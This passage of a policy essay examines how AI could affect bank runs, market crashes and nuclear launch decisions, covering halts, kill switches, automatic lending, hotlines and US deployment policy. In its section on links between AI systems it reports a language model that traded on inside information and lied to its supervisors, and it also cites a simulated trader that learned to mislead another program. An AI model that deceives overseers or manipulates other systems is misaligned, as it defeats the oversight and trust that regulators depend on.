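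The failure rates are a poor guide to real banks. Fu and colleagues chose settings in which failure was likely unless the players coordinated, and without an arrangement the players could not communicate. They did not run the game with people, so nobody knows whether people would have done better. Every depositor in a game was the same model, which makes it more likely that they would all stay or all withdraw. Without an arrangement, five of the seven models had the same result in all five of their bank games. DeepSeek always saved the bank, and four others never did. Yet DeepSeek's companies always defaulted. A regulator could not simply approve a "safe" model, because a model that is steady in one kind of crisis can run in another.

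Language models can also stand in for human depositors. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated depositors who read each other's posts in a network based on Twitter data from March 2023. Closer connections made runs faster and more likely, even when the bank's finances stayed the same. The simulation also reproduced the order in which the real banks failed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Rajan and Ruaño wrote part of Silicon Valley Bank's decline into the script and set it to fail at a lower level of withdrawals than the other banks.

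The model responded to danger in the same direction as people in an earlier laboratory experiment, but its choices varied less. If that is true of AI depositors in general, fewer of them would make the unusual choice to leave their money in place, and such choices can slow a run.

### Can the authorities see stress sooner?

AI could help supervisors notice trouble earlier, but lack of data was not the main problem at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's filings showed its bond losses and uninsured deposits. Some investors had been betting against its shares since April 2022, but 12 stock analysts still recommended buying them on 1 March 2023, while 11 recommended holding and one recommended selling. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* says supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was. Software that flagged the losses would have helped only if someone had then made the bank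 fix them.

Danielsson and Uthemann cite evidence that AI can beat other methods at predicting financial crises, but they doubt it will help much in predicting the next one. The details of each crisis are new, and no past data can show how a future finance minister will react. AI may be more useful in the middle of a crisis, when a supervisor needs to know within the hour which other banks have similar bonds and similar customers.

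Bank runs are rare, so most early warnings would be false, as with missile alarms. Under the act-or-wait rule, a single warning could still justify a private phone call to the bank, because the call would do little harm if the warning were false. Public action could start a run at a healthy bank, so it needs much stronger evidence.

The Bank of England has paid growing attention to AI traders in 2026. In March its financial policy committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets, according to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). In April the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. It was running simulations of herding that could make a sell-off worse, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI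 risks to financial system* (2026). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the financial policy committee, warned that AI traders might also collude, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The committee's assessment that month considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These warnings are about what could happen and do not rest on a known crash that AI agents caused.

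### Trading halts and kill switches

A trading halt stops everyone from trading for a set time, so that investors can check the facts and slower buyers can return. Kirilenko and colleagues want exchanges to pause trading briefly when sell orders far outnumber buy orders, and to reopen with an auction, where traders gain nothing by being a millisecond faster. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, a rule that left all investors, including AI, with only a 60% chance of getting out would bring the threshold back to 0.30.

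Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that halts will be enough. They accept that halts have contained the swings that high-frequency traders cause, but those traders usually deal in one security or a few closely related ones. An AI trader that works across many markets could predict a halt in one and sell in another. They give no example, but during the flash crash shares kept trading while futures were halted, which is the kind of opening such a trader would use. Traders who expect a halt also have a reason to sell before it comes, much as a state may strike first because it expects an attack. An unpredictable halt would avoid this, but it would also make investors wary of a market that might lock them in without warning.

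Halts are harder to use on banks. An investor who can't sell shares for five minutes has lost little, while a start-up that can't reach its account on payday may be unable to pay its staff. Even a short freeze also gives other banks' customers reason to fear that their own accounts could be frozen.

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) describes the more selective idea of shutting down the AI systems. Days earlier, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, had warned that AI traders reacting in unison might require new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). A switch would work well against one faulty program, such as one that keeps selling regardless of price. Using it on all the AI systems is riskier because some of them will be buying. In 2010 the market was short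 of buyers, and switching off every automated trader might have left it with even fewer.

### Automatic lending

Central banks can also discourage runs by lending to institutions that need cash. They usually prefer to decide case by case, but Danielsson and Uthemann argue that this could be too slow. They propose lending facilities that start automatically, for example when prices fall by a certain amount. If AI investors know that the central bank will step in at that point, they have no reason to bet on a deeper fall.

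In the model, if a facility could cover the exit of 20% of investors, another 20% would have to run before the system failed. With only AI investors, the threshold would drop from 0.50 to 0.30, the same as with only people and no facility. But the model assumes that a promised rescue does not change how much risk anyone takes. If banks responded by holding less cash and the system's strength fell by 0.1, half of the benefit would disappear.

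Silicon Valley Bank shows how large an automatic loan might have to be. A loan worth 20% of its deposits would have run out before the end of 9 March. Covering the next day's expected withdrawals as well would have taken 87%, and the bank did not have enough collateral to borrow what it needed. A bigger loan would also have raised the question of whether the bank was worth saving. A sound bank that is short of cash should get the money quickly, but if a bank's losses exceed its capital, the loan might do no more than pay the customers who leave first and leave the insurance fund with a larger bill.

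Telling the two apart takes judgment, and supervisors can do much of that work in advance. They could value a bank's bonds every week and agree on how much it may borrow against them. Lending within that limit could then be automatic, because the central bank would hold good collateral if the alarm proved false. Officials would still have to decide on any larger loan.

### Links between AI systems

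Danielsson and Uthemann's most unusual proposal is to connect the authorities' AI directly to the AI of private firms. Before stepping in, a central bank could ask each firm's system how it would react, combine the answers, send the result back and ask again. The Bank of England has run a similar but slower exercise with people. Danielsson and Uthemann think that AI could run more rounds in less time and with less trouble for the firms.

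Such a link could expose a bad plan before anyone carried it out. If every firm answers that it would sell the same bonds to raise cash, the central bank learns that its plan would crash the bond market. But a quick answer has to be honest to be useful. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an experiment in which researchers told a language model to make profits and obey securities law. The model traded on inside information and then lied to its supervisors about it. A firm may also want its system to hide a weak position from the regulator.

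Asking the questions could itself do harm. If the central bank asks fifty firms how they would respond to the closure of a particular bank, it gives all fifty the same alarming signal, and Danielsson and Uthemann themselves say that shared signals make coordinated runs possible. The central bank could reduce this danger by using invented banks or asking in calm times, but the answers would then be less relevant to the crisis at hand.

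They also suggest that firms share the design and settings of their models with the authorities, partly to limit any one firm's speed advantage. This has a similar problem, because if other firms could also adopt the shared design, the market would lose some of the variety that now helps sellers find buyers. Their plan for a register of the AI systems that firms use in critical work carries less risk, and would at least let supervisors see how many banks depend on the same model.

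A link between depositors might help more than a link to the central bank, if Fu and colleagues' results carry over to real banks. The closest real case is only partly encouraging. In March 2023 a group of large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic to show their confidence in it, but the money arrived six days after the run had begun, and the bank failed on 1 May. In the simulation, promises were most often followed by success when they came in the first few rounds, and the equivalent period in a modern run may last only hours.

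### A cyberattack during a panic

A cyberattack on a bank is more dangerous when its customers are already nervous. If a bank fails when its strength falls below 0.40, an attack that blocks some of its cash and lowers its strength by 0.1 does little to a bank at 0.70 but brings down one at 0.45. The attack also gives every customer the same signal at the same time, because none of them can log in.

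Danielsson and Uthemann fear that a hostile state could use AI to find such moments and then deny responsibility. Defenders have to watch the whole system because an attacker needs only one weak point. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, warned in 2026 that AI models were getting better at exploiting weaknesses, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*. An attacker might not need to break in. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulated trader that raised its profit by about 50% by learning to post messages that misled another trading program. A false rumour about a bank could similarly mislead AI systems that read the news for investors.

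Neither the flash crash nor the run on Silicon Valley Bank began with a cyberattack, so the case for this danger rests on reasoning rather than experience. An outage can slow a run at first, because customers can't log in to withdraw money. But by the time service returns, the bank has to be able to show that its records are intact and that it can pay. If it reopens before checking its records, it may pay out money it doesn't have, but if it stays closed, customers may conclude that their money is gone.

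## How can time for human judgment be protected?

Governments can best protect time for judgment by making sure, before a crisis begins, that they will lose little by waiting. A president who receives a missile warning gains more from submarines that can still retaliate the next day than from software that saves two minutes. Promises to keep a person in control are less useful on their own, because that person may have no time to think.

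### The minutes after a launch warning

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes about half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president alone can order a nuclear response. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how a warning reaches the president. Satellites detect the rocket's heat almost at once. Warning teams report to their commanders, who call in more senior people and, if the threat looks real, the president. Ground radars can detect the missile about ten minutes after launch. Officers compare the two sources because heat sensors and radars work on different physical principles, so they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

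Launching a response also takes time. A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), allowed about seven minutes between the president's decision and the land-based missiles reaching high altitude. These figures give a rough timetable for a 30-minute attack:

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| Almost at once | Satellites detect the rocket's heat |
| About 10 minutes | Radars can confirm the attack |
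| About 23 minutes | Last chance to order the land-based missiles out of their silos |
| About 30 minutes | The first warheads arrive |

This leaves 13 minutes between radar confirmation and the deadline, and officers need some of that time to assess the data, reach the president and explain the options. The usual estimate is that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. If the missile took only 15 minutes to arrive, the whole process would have to fit into about eight minutes.

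The deadline applies mainly to launching the land-based missiles before they are destroyed. As in Cuba in 1962, other options have looser deadlines. The president can wait to see whether the warning is false and, if the attack lands, retaliate with submarines.

### What AI could add or take away

Missile warning systems have long used simple, rule-based AI to recognise launches. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a newer American system, Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors that operators used to see separately. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) lists other possible uses. Software could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile, compare its heat with that of known launches, or detect a faulty sensor.

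Saving even two minutes could matter, because Lewis estimates that it would roughly double the president's time. AI might also help before any launch. A study by IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, suggests that officials could begin preparing options when they see early signs of an attack, which would leave more time for discussion later. But an opponent who notices these preparations may take them for the start of an attack.

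Better filtering can give officers too much confidence in the alarms that remain. In the earlier example of a warning system, real attacks made up 1 in 1,000 cases and a single alarm had a 9% chance of being real. Suppose AI removes 90% of the false alarms but also dismisses 5% of the real ones. An alarm that gets through now has a 48% chance of being real, but an officer who assumes that the software has already removed the false alarms may treat it as almost certainly real. The system would also miss about six attacks in 100 instead of one.

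Combining sensor data can also weaken the cross-check between satellites and radars. If the software shows only that an attack is 95% likely, officers cannot tell whether both sources detected it or one strong signal outweighed the lack of a signal from the other. A safer display would show the two results separately.

Some questions cannot be answered with any sensor. Knight-Boyle notes that warning systems cannot detect whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and that hypersonic gliders can change course, which makes their targets hard to predict. At workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025), presenters were more concerned about uncheckable AI results meant to support rapid decisions than about results that people could check without time pressure.

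US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, has described two aims for AI. Its commander said AI could give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. In its 2025 statement to Congress, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, the command said AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". These aims conflict if leaders use the time AI saves to decide sooner.

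### Forces that can wait

A president whose forces can survive a first strike does not have to act on a warning. The Carnegie Endowment has published a proposal called "decide under attack", which would let the president order a delayed response. The proposal argues that a president under time pressure might respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack.

The idea had support inside the government as early as the Carter administration. According to a critique from that administration, a president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but policy should not require such a quick decision. The United States has nevertheless kept the option of launching on warning. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the option say it deters attack and does no harm, because the president remains free to wait.

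That freedom is less useful if the command system encourages haste. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina, a policy analyst, want to take land-based missiles off alert so that nobody can launch them within minutes. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, objected in an interview with Knight-Boyle that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off. He added that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert, and whichever finished first would have a reason to strike.

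These are serious objections to switching missiles off, but they do not apply to a policy of leaving them on without planning to launch on warning. An opponent could not verify such a policy and so would not be much reassured by it, but it would still protect against an American mistake.

Waiting also requires a command system that can survive an attack. IDA considers an attack on national leaders the most worrying threat to decision time, and a submarine cannot retaliate if nobody can send it an order. The United States keeps airborne command posts for this reason. Knight-Boyle sees no obvious drawback to improving communications and protecting them from cyberattack. Relying on submarines also assumes that AI will not make it possible to find them.

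### Second approvals and required pauses

Requiring a second approval slows a decision because the leader has to reach and persuade another official. One bill before Congress would require lawmakers to approve a nuclear first strike. Another would require the Secretary of Defense to certify that the president's order was valid and legal. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, would also require certification by the Attorney General, but would waive both certifications if the United States were under attack.

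These proposals mostly concern cases in which no missiles are on the way. Waiting then usually does little harm and a mistake could kill millions of people, so the act-or-wait rule strongly favours a second opinion. Even critics of the president's sole authority accept that there would be no time to consult Congress during a nuclear attack.

There are few recorded cases of second approvals, and most were improvised. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was so worried by President Richard Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to check any nuclear order with him or the Secretary of State, though they would have had no duty to obey him. General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have questioned an unexplained order, but such a check depends on the character of whoever is on duty.

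Adding people to a launch decision does not necessarily add judgment. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them, so six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping the launch. The crews also have almost no information about why the president gave the order. To be useful, a second approver needs to see the evidence and have the power to block the order.

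Knight-Boyle objects that such a veto may be unconstitutional, that a president can appoint a loyal Secretary of Defense, and that the second official may be dead or unreachable. A list of deputies would partly solve the last problem. If each of three officials were unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be unreachable once in 8,000 cases. But an attack on Washington could kill all three at once, which is a good reason to limit the rule to first use.

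Required pauses can also be used for smaller decisions, much as markets use trading halts. If the intelligence on a fixed site is more than a year old, targeting software could block a strike until a named officer has checked a recent image. Commanders reportedly bypassed similar warnings before the Minab strike, so the officer who can lift the block should not be under pressure to supply targets.

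### Hotlines

A hotline lets leaders explain an ambiguous move before the other side reacts. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline set up after the Cuban crisis to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

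Military officers have similar links. On 10 May 2025 Pakistan's director of military operations phoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed that both sides would stop firing in less than an hour and a half. Other governments had also been pressing both sides to stop, so the call doesn't fully explain the agreement. Each side soon accused the other of violating it.

A hotline only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Reassurance can also be hard to trust, because a government planning an attack would deny it too. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart in 2020 and early 2021 to say that no attack was coming, but the Chinese had to decide whether to believe him.

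A call is more convincing when it includes something the other side can check, such as an aircraft's course. But it may come too late once missiles are in the air. Advance notice avoids that problem. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range missiles, so that a test would not look like an attack.

### Promises to keep people in control

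On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made similar commitments. The Pentagon said in February 2026 that it still required a "human in the loop" and was not considering any change, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

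These promises rule out a machine that launches by itself, which no government is known to be planning, but they do not limit how much AI shapes what the leader sees. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, told the newspaper that the question is "to what extent will AI impact that human decision-making". Strategic Command's wording goes further than the statement by Biden and Xi because it requires a person in all actions critical to "informing" the president as well as to carrying out the order. Other governments could adopt that wording, although outsiders could not easily verify that they followed it.

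In the broadest UN effort on this issue, the 75 countries committed to a treaty banning nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed states on 4 December 2026 to keep the weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a commitment to develop rules by 2028, though Russian opposition had weakened that commitment, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks concern weapons that choose their own targets, so a treaty might not cover decision support systems such as Maven.

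The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers more of the software in use today. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states promise to test military AI for defined uses, train staff to recognise automation bias, and have senior officials oversee the riskiest applications. The declaration is not legally binding, provides for no inspections, and sets no minimum time for human review. An early draft included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out.

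### Speed and testing in US policy

The United States now puts much more weight on deploying AI quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War (2026). He ordered officials to make the newest AI models deployable within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the board should look for obstacles.

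Hegseth's main reason is that military AI is a race. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI may not do quite what its users intend. He also argued that troops should not have to work with models that are months or years old. This argument has some merit, because an outdated model may make mistakes that a newer one would avoid. Microsoft took 18 months to offer GPT-4 on the government's top-secret network, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

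President Donald Trump followed on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and for depending on single suppliers, and said that competitors were deploying AI with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and gave officials until 3 October to submit standard testing methods.

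Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from careful governance to rapid adoption, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious approach than the administration's earlier one. The memorandum supports both readings, but the order of events favours the first, because Hegseth announced the 30-day target almost nine months before the standard testing methods were due.

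Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. They are only partly right about responsibility, because the memorandum assigns the testing methods to the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence. Their point about capacity is stronger, since in May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in staff or facilities to evaluate them. It also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators will learn to distrust and work around a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, which defeats the purpose of deploying it early.

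Some testing fits easily into 30 days. To be 95% confident that a tool errs less than once in 1,000 cases, evaluators need about 3,000 independent trials without an error, or 100 a day. A computer can run that many if each question has a known answer, such as which rule in a manual applies. Evaluators cannot run 3,000 realistic crisis simulations with experienced officers in a month, and few crisis questions have a known answer.

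The Pentagon could therefore release a model quickly for searching documents and wait longer before using it to rank targets or assess warnings. Hegseth's target for how soon software reaches users applies to both uses. The target doesn't cover how fast users decide, but testing before release can affect the time they have. If evaluators find a model's weaknesses in advance, officers don't have to look for them during a crisis, when they may have no time. Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on deployment speed and operational cycle times for the priority projects, but he did not ask for a measure of how often the tools misled their users.

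### Does the slower side lose?

The main objection to all these safeguards is that a side that slows down will lose to one that does not. This is true when waiting causes an irreversible loss. The Republic reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the example of having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A person might not be able to pick out the target in time, and he argued that an automatic interception in space carries little risk. His dispute with Anthropic was partly about such cases, but Anthropic says it had agreed to let the military use its model for missile defence.

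The speed and harm of a decision matter more than whether it is military:

| Decision | Cost of waiting an hour | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept an incoming missile | Whatever the missile hits | Usually one interceptor |
| Disconnect an infected laptop | The malware may spread | A few hours' work |
| Bomb a building that cannot move | Usually little | Possibly many lives |
| Retaliate for a suspected nuclear attack | Little, if submarines and command survive | Nuclear war |

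In the first two cases, officials should set the rules in advance and let software act. Even in these cases, the harm a mistake would do can change. Automatic air defence, for example, becomes much more dangerous when friendly aircraft share the sky, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 show. Missile defence could also give a president time to think by stopping the attack, but Russia and China cite American defences as a reason for building new weapons that can get past them.

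The objection fails in the last two cases, because the side that waits an hour gives up little or nothing. That side can still use fast analysis to check its evidence. A government that decided faster than its adversary and struck first on a false warning would have started a war.

Mobile missile launchers are a harder case because they may fire or drive away within the hour, so a commander cannot wait for a long review. But a mistaken strike could kill the people in a passing bus. Staff can still do some of the checking before the war by mapping schools and hospitals near likely launch sites and agreeing which strikes need a lawyer or a second commander. The commander then has to check only what staff could not check in advance, such as whether the vehicle is really a launcher and who is near it now.
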